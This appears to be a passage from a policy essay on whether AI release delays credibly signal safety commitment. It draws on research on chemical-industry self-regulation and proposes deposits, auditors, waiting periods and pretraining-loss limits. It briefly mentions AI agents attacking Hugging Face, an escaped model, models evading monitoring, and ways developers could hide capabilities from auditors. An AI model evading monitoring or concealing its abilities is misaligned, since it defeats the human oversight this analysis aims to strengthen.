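Firms in a voluntary program may pollute less than nonmembers because cleaner firms are more likely to join, which economists call selection, or because firms cut their emissions after joining. The table shows average emissions in three invented programs, on a scale where nonmembers start at 100.

| Program | Members before | Members after | Nonmembers before | Nonmembers after |
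|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 72 | 100 | 90 |
| C | 110 | 105 | 100 | 90 |

In both program A and program B, members end up 20 percent cleaner than nonmembers, so someone who sees only the later figures can't tell the two programs apart. Program A's members were already cleaner when they joined, and both groups then cut their emissions by a tenth. Joining showed which firms were clean but had no effect on their emissions. In program B, members cut their emissions by 28 percent after joining, though joining revealed nothing about a firm's past. Program C attracts dirtier firms, which then improve more slowly than other firms.

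To judge a developer's priorities from a release delay, an observer needs to know whether developers committed to safety are more likely to delay than imitators (selection). A regulator also cares whether delays make releases safer (improvement), since even an imitator's delay can prevent harm.

### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that all its members had to adopt. Nash writes in a chapter on such codes that trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices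 only in industries that the public and the government distrust.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

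*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the Responsible Care program with the rest of the US chemical industry from 1987 to 1996. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the program in 1990. It added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

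Large firms, firms that made mostly chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to belong. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But among firms similar in these respects, dirtier firms and those in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to belong.

About 9 percent of firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a firm with that average chance of belonging would have had a chance of about 12 percent if its emissions were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much firms typically differ) and about 6 percent if they were one standard deviation lower. Suppose an outsider thinks a firm is equally likely to be the cleaner or the dirtier of these two. Although membership advertised cleanliness, learning that the firm belongs should lower the outsider's probability that it is the cleaner one from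 a half to 6/(6 + 12), or a third.

King and Lenox acknowledge a more innocent explanation for part of this, which is that members may have reported their emissions more accurately than nonmembers and so looked dirtier by comparison.

### Why poor performers wanted to belong

A heavy polluter is more likely than a clean firm to face lawsuits, protests and inspections, so it gains more from looking responsible. After an accident, it can point to its membership in the program as proof that it followed accepted practice. Before the program existed, each company responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. King and Lenox describe a common code as a "smoke screen" that hides those differences.

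Joining was also inexpensive for poor performers. The association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them," so a firm with a lot of pollution to clean up could take its time. This is the opposite of what a separating equilibrium requires, because the firms that outsiders wanted to screen out gained the most from membership and could postpone most of the expense.

Some dirty firms joined to learn from the association's workshops on pollution control, where firms that hadn't yet made the basic improvements had the most to learn. Outsiders couldn't distinguish them from firms that joined to look cleaner than they were.

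Lenox and Nash compared the programs of four trade associations in 2003. They found that heavy polluters were drawn to programs without real penalties, but not to one whose association had been willing to expel members.

### What members did afterward

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than nonmembers. On average, members fell behind nonmembers each year by about 6 percent of a standard deviation in emissions. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they relied on firms that joined or left during the period, so they were cautious about saying that the program made its members worse.

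From 1990, after the program began, nonmembers cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' cuts sped up by less than 2 points. One possible reason is that activists and officials turned their attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, a voluntary program can make an industry cleaner even when membership is a poor guide to which companies are clean.

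Slow improvement among members is hard to interpret. The program may have made firms complacent, or the firms that joined may have been the ones that were going to improve slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking for plants that were in the program for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey leads the company to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Any later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then better evidence of the effect of membership.

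With this method, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar nonmembers. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled about four years of typical reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. The earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no effect in most calculations and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in others. Neither version found that the program reduced the average plant's pollution.

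Membership did, however, seem to prevent accidents. Across 2,963 plants over the same years, the estimated reduction was about three accidents a year for every 100 plants by one method and about two-thirds of an accident by another. An explosion stops production and injures the company's own workers, so even a selfish firm has reason to prevent one. It has less reason to cut routine emissions that mostly affect other people. A developer might similarly use a delay to fix the faults that would hurt its own business and leave those that would mainly hurt other people.

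In 2005, the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. An auditor can only certify what a standard requires, and the original codes required procedures rather than results.

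All four research teams in the table compared members with nonmembers in the US chemical industry.

| Study | Plants and years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Emissions relative to similar plants | Members improved more slowly or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | Membership raised it by 15.9% |
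| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after compulsory audits | No detectable effect of audits |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory audits | No significant effect of audits |

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, publishes its own figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulfur oxide emissions by 45 percent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent and the number of plants reporting such emissions by 14 percent. Without the same figures for nonmembers, nobody can tell how much the program contributed to these changes.

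### ISO 14001 and outside auditors

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A plant that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, make a plan to correct problems and put named people in charge of it. The first audit and the system it covers cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and auditors return every year. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limits on pollution. A plant with a poor legal record can join and doesn't have to show that its record has improved.

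Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US plants that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which held a certificate by the end of 2001. On average, the plants violated clean air rules for 2.7 of the 24 months in 2000 and 2001. After adjusting for the plants' earlier records and other influences on the decision to join, they estimated that certification reduced the time in violation by about 1.8 months, with a margin of error running from less than a week and a half to almost three and a half months.

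Their estimates also show that plants were more likely to seek a certificate if they were inspected often or released more toxic pollution. Plants that had been in violation of the law for a little under half of 1995 and 1996 were the most likely to join, while those with no violations or near-constant violations were less likely to. Potoski and Prakash suggest that plants in the middle may have had the most to gain from a better reputation.

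Toffel reached a different conclusion about who joined. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of US manufacturing plants, he found that the standard attracted companies that already performed better than others and that they improved further after adopting it. The size and significance of his results varied a good deal with the comparison group and the measure of performance, which may partly explain the disagreement. For example, a well-run plant can emit more than others because its product is dirtier to make.

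Researchers agree more about improvement. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* analyzed more than 3,000 plants and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied transportation equipment makers and thought that encouraging certification might work for large firms. Other researchers have found less consistent results.

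If the improvement is real, a certificate is a better guide to a plant's future performance than to its past performance, which still helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine regulators, and all of them saw certification as a sign of some commitment to the environment, though one said that very few of them would give a certified plant an "auto pass".

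Toffel, like Potoski and Prakash, suspects that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. But Responsible Care later added audits without measurable improvement, which makes this explanation less certain. One difference is that each plant's owner chose ISO 14001 and its audits, whereas the chemical association imposed audits on companies that had joined under easier terms. Those companies could avoid the audits only by leaving the industry's main lobbying group. Another difference is that Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with existing law, which better record-keeping can improve even if emissions stay the same.

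### The nuclear industry's inspectors

US electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams include engineers from other utilities, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

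Rees's title refers to the risk the utilities shared. Another serious accident at one company's reactor could have led the government to close everyone's, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants. The institute could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own findings to the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

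Outsiders could learn nothing about a particular utility from its membership alone, because every company with a reactor belonged (a case of pooling). Universal membership also makes the institute's success hard to prove. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, researchers can't easily isolate a program's effect when nearly every firm joins at the same time. Reactors may have become safer because of the institute, stricter regulation or experience.

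Regulation limited competition between electric companies, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs seldom lost customers to a rival. But an AI developer that stops to fix a model can lose customers within weeks.

The leading AI developers may be somewhat exposed to each other's failures, since the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face led politicians to propose rules for the whole industry. But *Penalties for industrial accidents*, which examines the 2010 explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, suggests that even an accident of that size may not significantly reduce the share returns of oil and gas firms. Firms have less reason to police each other if investors expect them to escape the consequences of a competitor's disaster.

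### CVS stops selling cigarettes

The closest parallel to a release delay is a sacrifice that one company makes alone. In February 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. It expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, including smokers' other purchases on the same visit. That was less than 2 percent of its revenue, but cigarettes were profitable, and the company estimated the loss at 17 cents a share, or roughly 4 percent of its annual earnings.

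CVS also said it had found ways to make up the lost profit, and it left its profit forecast unchanged. But if CVS could have earned that money while still selling cigarettes, it gave up the full 17 cents.

Some of CVS's gains did depend on ending cigarette sales. CVS was trying to become a health care company. It ran walk-in clinics, managed prescription coverage for employers and insurers, and wanted to work more closely with hospitals. Selling cigarettes was awkward for a company with those plans. When it finished removing tobacco from its stores that September, a month early, it renamed itself CVS Health. It then offered employers a drug plan that could charge their workers up to $15 extra for a prescription filled at a pharmacy that sold tobacco, so competitors that kept selling cigarettes could lose customers.

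The other big drugstore chains, Walgreens and Rite Aid, kept selling cigarettes. This suggests that stopping would have been expensive for them, and a good signal has to be expensive. But they had less to gain from stopping, because they didn't have a prescription management business on the scale of CVS's. A chain with CVS's strategy might well have stopped even if it had no concern for smokers, while a chain that cared about smokers might have kept selling cigarettes because it depended on the revenue.

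CVS's later record supports this caution. In 2022, it agreed to pay about $5 billion to settle claims over its pharmacies' part in the opioid epidemic, without admitting wrongdoing. Walgreens agreed to pay a similar amount. The settlements offer little support for reading CVS's tobacco decision as evidence that it was more careful than Walgreens with dangerous products.

### Which of these features a release delay has

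| Voluntary burden | Cost | Outside checks | Penalty for falling short | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, first decade | Chosen by each company | None required | Expulsion, never used | Emissions |
| ISO 14001 | $25,000 to over $100,000 per plant at first | Yearly audits | Weak | Violations and emissions |
| Nuclear institute | Inspections and repairs | Engineers from other utilities | Regulator can close the plant | Shutdowns and accidents |
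| CVS and tobacco | About $2 billion in sales a year | Any shopper | Public embarrassment | Empty shelves |
| AI release delay | Varies, seldom known | Few | Usually none | Launch date |

Cost alone doesn't explain which of these burdens gave outsiders useful information. An ISO 14001 certificate costs a large manufacturer almost nothing compared with what CVS gave up, yet certified plants seem to have improved, while CVS's tobacco decision was a poor guide to how it handled opioids. Results were better where someone outside the company regularly checked its work, and a regulator also backed the best-regarded program. King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

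A release delay can be far more expensive than anything in the table, which is its main strength as evidence. But outsiders can see only that a model isn't on sale, and usually not whether it was ready or how the developer used the extra weeks. A developer that ends a delay early, or spends it on marketing, generally faces no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, which could provide some of the missing checks.

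A delay also differs from a program because no association decides what counts as one. Responsible Care's codes were loose, but every member adopted the same ones. Each AI developer picks the length of its own delay and the test that ends it, so two developers can both say they waited until a model was safe and mean very different things. But a developer that acts alone can't hide among a program's members, and its delay is at least its own decision, as CVS's was.

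### Counting pollution and counting catastrophes

All the findings about factories depend on a measure of harm. US law had required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began, and without those reports researchers could not have shown that the program attracted dirtier firms. Even those data are rough. King and Lenox's main model explained only about 7 percent of the differences in how fast firms improved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger question the figures King and Lenox used for the yearly change in a plant's output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

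Nobody can measure a developer's contribution to the risk of a catastrophe in this way. If careful developers had a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year and careless developers a 2 percent chance, researchers would need about 2,300 developer-years of data on each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With three developers in each group, that would take more than 750 years. The researchers who studied chemical accidents had up to 41,000 plant-years of data, from nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years.

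Smaller failures by AI systems are common enough to count. Outside testers can record how often a model deceives its users or takes unauthorized actions, and compare developers that delay releases with those that don't. This comparison would be useful, but it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. In the chemical industry, Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents while raising pollution, so anyone who looked only at accidents would have been badly wrong about pollution.

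## Making a delay harder to fake

A release delay usually lacks the outside checks and regulatory backing of the better industrial programs, but a developer can arrange some of both before the delay begins. The arrangements it needs depend on when the delay costs it money and whether it can still reverse its decision.

### When the developer pays

The four mechanisms in the CSET study of the first Claude delay come from research on how a state can show that it is willing to fight. The political scientist James Fearon described two of them, sunk costs and tied hands, in 1997. Few real signals involve only one mechanism. Mobilizing troops, for example, costs money immediately and also makes backing down more embarrassing.

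In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these features separately gives two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. The four mechanisms also help to classify other delays.

| What the developer does | Mechanism | When it pays |
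|---|---|---|
| Completes a six-week delay | Sunk cost | It has already lost the sales |
| Holds a model back with no end date | Installment costs | Every week, for as long as it waits |
| Promises to delay if tests find a serious fault | Tied hands | If it breaks the promise |
| Leaves a deposit that it gets back after waiting | Reducible cost | At the start, with a refund later |

A completed delay is the easiest to judge, because the developer can't take it back. A developer can end an open-ended delay at any time by launching the model. Quek contrasts installments like these, which the sender can stop, with ones the sender can't escape, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base that would be even more expensive to dismantle. An observer should therefore give a developer full credit only for the weeks that have already passed. When Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on November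 30, at least a month of it remained.

Quek adds that a sender may have to bind itself before anyone believes it will keep paying installments. A developer could do this with a deposit. In the earlier example, being believed is worth $600 million, and each week of waiting costs an imitator $100 million and a committed developer a net $60 million. If outsiders rewarded a developer as soon as it announced an 8-week delay, an imitator would announce one, collect the $600 million and launch on time anyway.

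Suppose the developer must first leave $600 million with a trustee and forfeits it by launching early. An imitator would then gain nothing by announcing a delay and launching early, and would end up $200 million worse off if it waited, so it doesn't make the announcement. Waiting costs a committed developer $480 million, but it gets its deposit back and ends up $120 million ahead overall, not counting interest on the deposit.

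A promise to delay only if tests find a serious fault is much cheaper to make. If the chance of finding one is one in four, the developer's expected cost is only a quarter of what the delay would cost. To deter the same imitator, the promised delay would have to last at least 24 weeks instead of 6, and breaking the promise would have to cost at least $2.4 billion. Developers have broken or dropped promises for far less. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026 and still came first in that summer's safety ranking.

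In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. That is a point in favor of deposits, but the experiments measured how credible people found a signal, and people can misjudge credibility.

### What carries over from states to companies

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four mechanisms to governments. In its scenario, the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. A rival that expects the US to use this power against it may attack first, so the US wants to show that it won't. The US's type is how much it would want to exploit the power once it had the AI.

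Sunk costs are a weak signal of restraint here because an aggressive government has so much to gain that it would accept almost any loss to look restrained, then wait until it was strong enough to strike. Tying hands works only if breaking the promise would do more harm to the government than even a very aggressive one would gain. If exploiting the power is worth 10 and the damage to the country's reputation is 3, an aggressive government gains 7 by making the promise and then breaking it.

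Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a signal has to remain convincing after the sender has become much stronger. A penalty that looks severe now may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer. They also describe a type shift problem. In the standard games, a state's type never changes, but real governments change, and so do the people in them.

Both problems apply to AI developers. A developer gains more by breaking a promise as its models become more valuable, so a fixed dollar penalty deters it less every year. A penalty set as a share of revenue would at least grow with sales.

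People also leave. Amodei left OpenAI, and most of its board left in 2023. Suppose an outsider is certain that a developer is committed today, but thinks there is a 15 percent chance each year that new managers or investors will turn it into an imitator. The outsider would be 61 percent sure that the developer will still be committed after three years. That is too low for the race between Alder and Birch, where Birch needed to be more than two-thirds sure that Alder would take care.

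A promise to the public also works only if the public would punish the developer for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the US seemed to benefit. Customers may be just as forgiving of a developer that breaks its promise by selling them a better model sooner, since the delay was often meant to protect people they don't know.

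Companies have one advantage over states because courts can enforce their contracts. A developer can agree to pay a penalty if it launches early, whereas nobody can reliably collect a fine from a superpower. A developer can also remove its option to launch, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee when a state does it. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in September when it abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model, though it was free to start another.

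*Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a more hopeful conclusion than its hardest case suggests. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such power, that the US will get it, or that the US would use it against the rival. If the rival gives each of these a probability of one-half, it sees a one-in-eight chance of disaster. A signal that halves the last probability lowers that chance to one in sixteen, which may be enough to prevent an attack. Likewise, most people judging a developer don't need certainty.

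### Giving defenders a head start

In the deposit example, the length of the delay was given. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long a developer should wait if its model is good at finding flaws in software. They use a Stackelberg game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker, in which the lab moves first. It commits to a release policy that sets when each of the others can use the new model. The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw.

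The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new software to see what changed. Each attempt at a step may fail, and a better model makes success more likely.

For a simplified version, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 using the old model and 0.5 using the new one, shipping a finished patch always takes one round, and users install it immediately. The race lasts 12 rounds. Using average times:

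| Who has the new model | Attack ready after | Patch out after | Rounds of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 rounds | 16 rounds | 2 |
| Both sides | 4 rounds | 7 rounds | 3 |
| Defender only | 10 rounds | 7 rounds | 0 |

Giving the AI model to both attacker and defender speeds both up, but the attacker still finishes first and has longer to do damage. The gap between them closes if only the defender gets it. In their full model, Landolt and colleagues also find that early access for defenders works better than either releasing the AI model to the public immediately or withholding it from everyone. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

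The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus what the lab loses by delaying the public release. Suppose 4 weeks of early access prevent $400 million of damage, 8 weeks prevent $600 million, and 12 weeks, the longest option, prevent $650 million.

| Weekly cost of delay | Best length of early access |
|---|---|
| Below $12.5 million | 12 weeks |
| $12.5 million to $50 million | 8 weeks |
| $50 million to $100 million | 4 weeks |
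| Above $100 million | None |

The lab chooses a delay between zero and the maximum only when each week of waiting costs between $12.5 million and $100 million. If a week costs less than that, the lab waits as long as it can, and if it costs more, the lab doesn't wait at all.

This lab counts other people's losses in full, so it is a committed developer by assumption. A developer that gave those losses half as much weight would have cutoffs half as high, and would launch immediately at any cost above $50 million a week. A 4-week delay therefore distinguishes the two at $75 million a week, but at $5 million both wait 12 weeks and an observer can't tell them apart. An imitator that gives others' losses no weight waits only if it expects a reward. Anyone judging an early access program such as Project Glasswing should therefore ask what each week of delay cost the developer after subtracting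 what the selected users paid.

Some of the full model's inputs are rough estimates. Landolt and colleagues consulted a panel of language models to estimate how much AI helps each side, though early access remained the best policy across the range of estimates. The game also includes only one lab. If a rival releases a comparable model after four weeks, the attacker catches up and the first lab's remaining delay no longer protects anyone.

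### Four practical devices

Developers already use or have proposed four devices that could support a delay.

| Device | What it can verify | Who can waive it | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold published in advance | That the reason for stopping existed before the test result | The developer, by revising its policy | Run weak tests, or leave the threshold vague |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether the model was ready, and who is using it | The developer, by ending their access | Restrict what they see or publish |
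| 14-day wait before a model helps build others | Little, unless someone inside checks | Anthropic | Argue about when training ended or what counts as research |
| Limit on pretraining loss | How well the model predicts an agreed text | Nobody has decided | Make the loss look worse, or improve the model later in training |

### Thresholds published in advance

In their safety frameworks, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This creates an if-then commitment: if a model has such a capability, the developer won't release it until certain protections are in place.

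A published threshold makes it harder for a developer to blame safety for a late or weak model, because the developer has to name the threshold the model crossed. But an imitator may also comply with a strict rule, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause. Adopting the rule is more informative than complying with it, but only if the developer expects to reach the threshold soon, because a promise about capabilities that are ten years away barely constrains the developer.

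The main weakness is that the developer writes the rule, runs the test and can loosen either. Anthropic, for example, loosened a security standard just before a launch in May 2025. A developer could prevent this by agreeing that any looser rule will apply only to models whose training starts after the change. Observers should ask for this commitment and for outsiders to run at least some of the tests. Neither change would settle how long a delay should last because, as Landolt and colleagues point out, the frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when.

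### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with roughly an employee's access can see things that a press release can't establish. Amodei has proposed legislation under which they would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Lifland quotes the proposal and supports it on this point. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators of this kind. Such evaluators could also read the launch schedule, which someone judging a delay needs most.

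In the earlier example where obstacles stopped half of all developers, a delay alone raised the estimate from 0.30 to only 0.36. Suppose an evaluator always recognizes a model that was ready to launch, but wrongly approves one in ten that weren't. If the evaluator confirms that the delayed model was ready, the estimate rises to 0.50. If the evaluator instead wrongly approves half of the models that weren't ready, the estimate rises to 0.40, which is only a little higher than with no evaluator.

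Evaluators may become lenient because they need the company's permission to stay. Until a law requires developers to give evaluators access, a developer can withdraw it or keep them away from a particular project. An observer should ask who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they may tell a regulator about a problem without the company's consent.

Anthropic's own risk reports are long, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators were supposed to fix this, but the company can still restrict what they make public.

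METR's report on Anthropic's rate of progress, from around the start of November, is an example. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) observes that METR "weren't allowed to share almost any of the relevant data." The report's main graph labels some models only by number, so readers have to guess which they are. METR's assessment counted against the idea that progress had merely jumped once, when Mythos arrived. But when dprkay redrew the graph with other trend lines, a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fit the points quite well. Without the underlying data, readers have trouble choosing between that explanation and METR's.

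Some redactions are necessary because a full report could help rivals or thieves, but others may be less so. Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss. If it did, Anthropic decided about a month later that it could publish its loss curve after all. Evaluators could reduce the problem by listing the kinds of information they removed, who asked for each removal and whether their conclusions depend on it. They could also set a date for reconsidering each redaction.

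### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's November package included an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

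The rule sets Anthropic back only a little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up their work by 20 percent, they could make up for 14 days without it in a little over two days. An imitator might accept that loss for the goodwill alone, and it might want two weeks anyway to test a new model before using it on its own systems.

The delays add up if a developer applies the rule to model after model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.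 Häggström multiplies 14 days by six more generations of Claude and gets 84 days, a similar order of magnitude.

Häggström also points out that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 day delay unless its competitors must do the same. A legal requirement would slow everyone and probably prevent more harm, but compliance wouldn't distinguish a committed developer from an imitator. A developer that voluntarily waited 60 days while its rivals didn't wait would give much better evidence of its commitment.

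The rule's wording lets Anthropic decide when training has ended, which models advance the frontier and which research is about capabilities. A developer that wanted to evade the rule could keep training a model for months while using unfinished versions of it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version that an outsider could check. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could waive the delay for one named version to deal with a specific emergency, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the waiver. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was too weak to be covered would face a penalty.

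A hash proves that a particular version existed on a particular day, but it doesn't show what people did with it. For that, the auditor would need usage logs and a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They settle on one that errs on the side of including harmless work, but they reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does, because it would include safety research.

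### Limits on pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more measurable limit based on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one-half lowers the perplexity to 2.

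In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use these and other figures to set common limits. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood. That disclosure is itself an irreversible sacrifice, which makes it more convincing than an appeal for transparency would have been.

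*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A limit at the current level would therefore have stopped OpenAI's next model quite soon. It is harder to tell whether the limit would have stopped OpenAI before its rivals, because companies prepare their text differently and their figures aren't directly comparable.

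Pachocki named other difficulties, including that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of his three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

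凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. OpenAI's curve supports the objection, since Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

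Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse by adjusting its training, without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct answers a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

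The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, also raised by Larsen and colleagues, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Once the limit ended, or a company broke it, the unused discoveries could let that company catch up very quickly.

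Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger but harder to measure, and a developer that runs the tests itself can more easily influence the results. Anthropic would naturally prefer measures that fit its own waiting period, but Kaplan's first objection is still strong because it relies on models whose abilities are well known. Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit is incomplete but favor it as a start if a reasonable third party enforces it. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who that would be.

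Loss may be more useful as evidence about a single delay than as a limit for the whole industry. A developer that gave an evaluator its model's loss when pretraining ended could later show that weak pretraining results weren't the reason for a delay. Google would have found it harder to use safety as an excuse for delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro if someone outside the company had already had such figures.

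### When rivals agree to slow down

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman hopes that developers can agree on common limits. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea a little differently, as limits that each lab could adopt individually. The difference matters legally because the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether its purpose was good, but a company is generally free to decide on its own to delay a product.

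Safety isn't a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an objection to Congress's decision to favor competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train no model beyond a certain loss, a court could reject their safety defense for the same reason. Their accord with the White House doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

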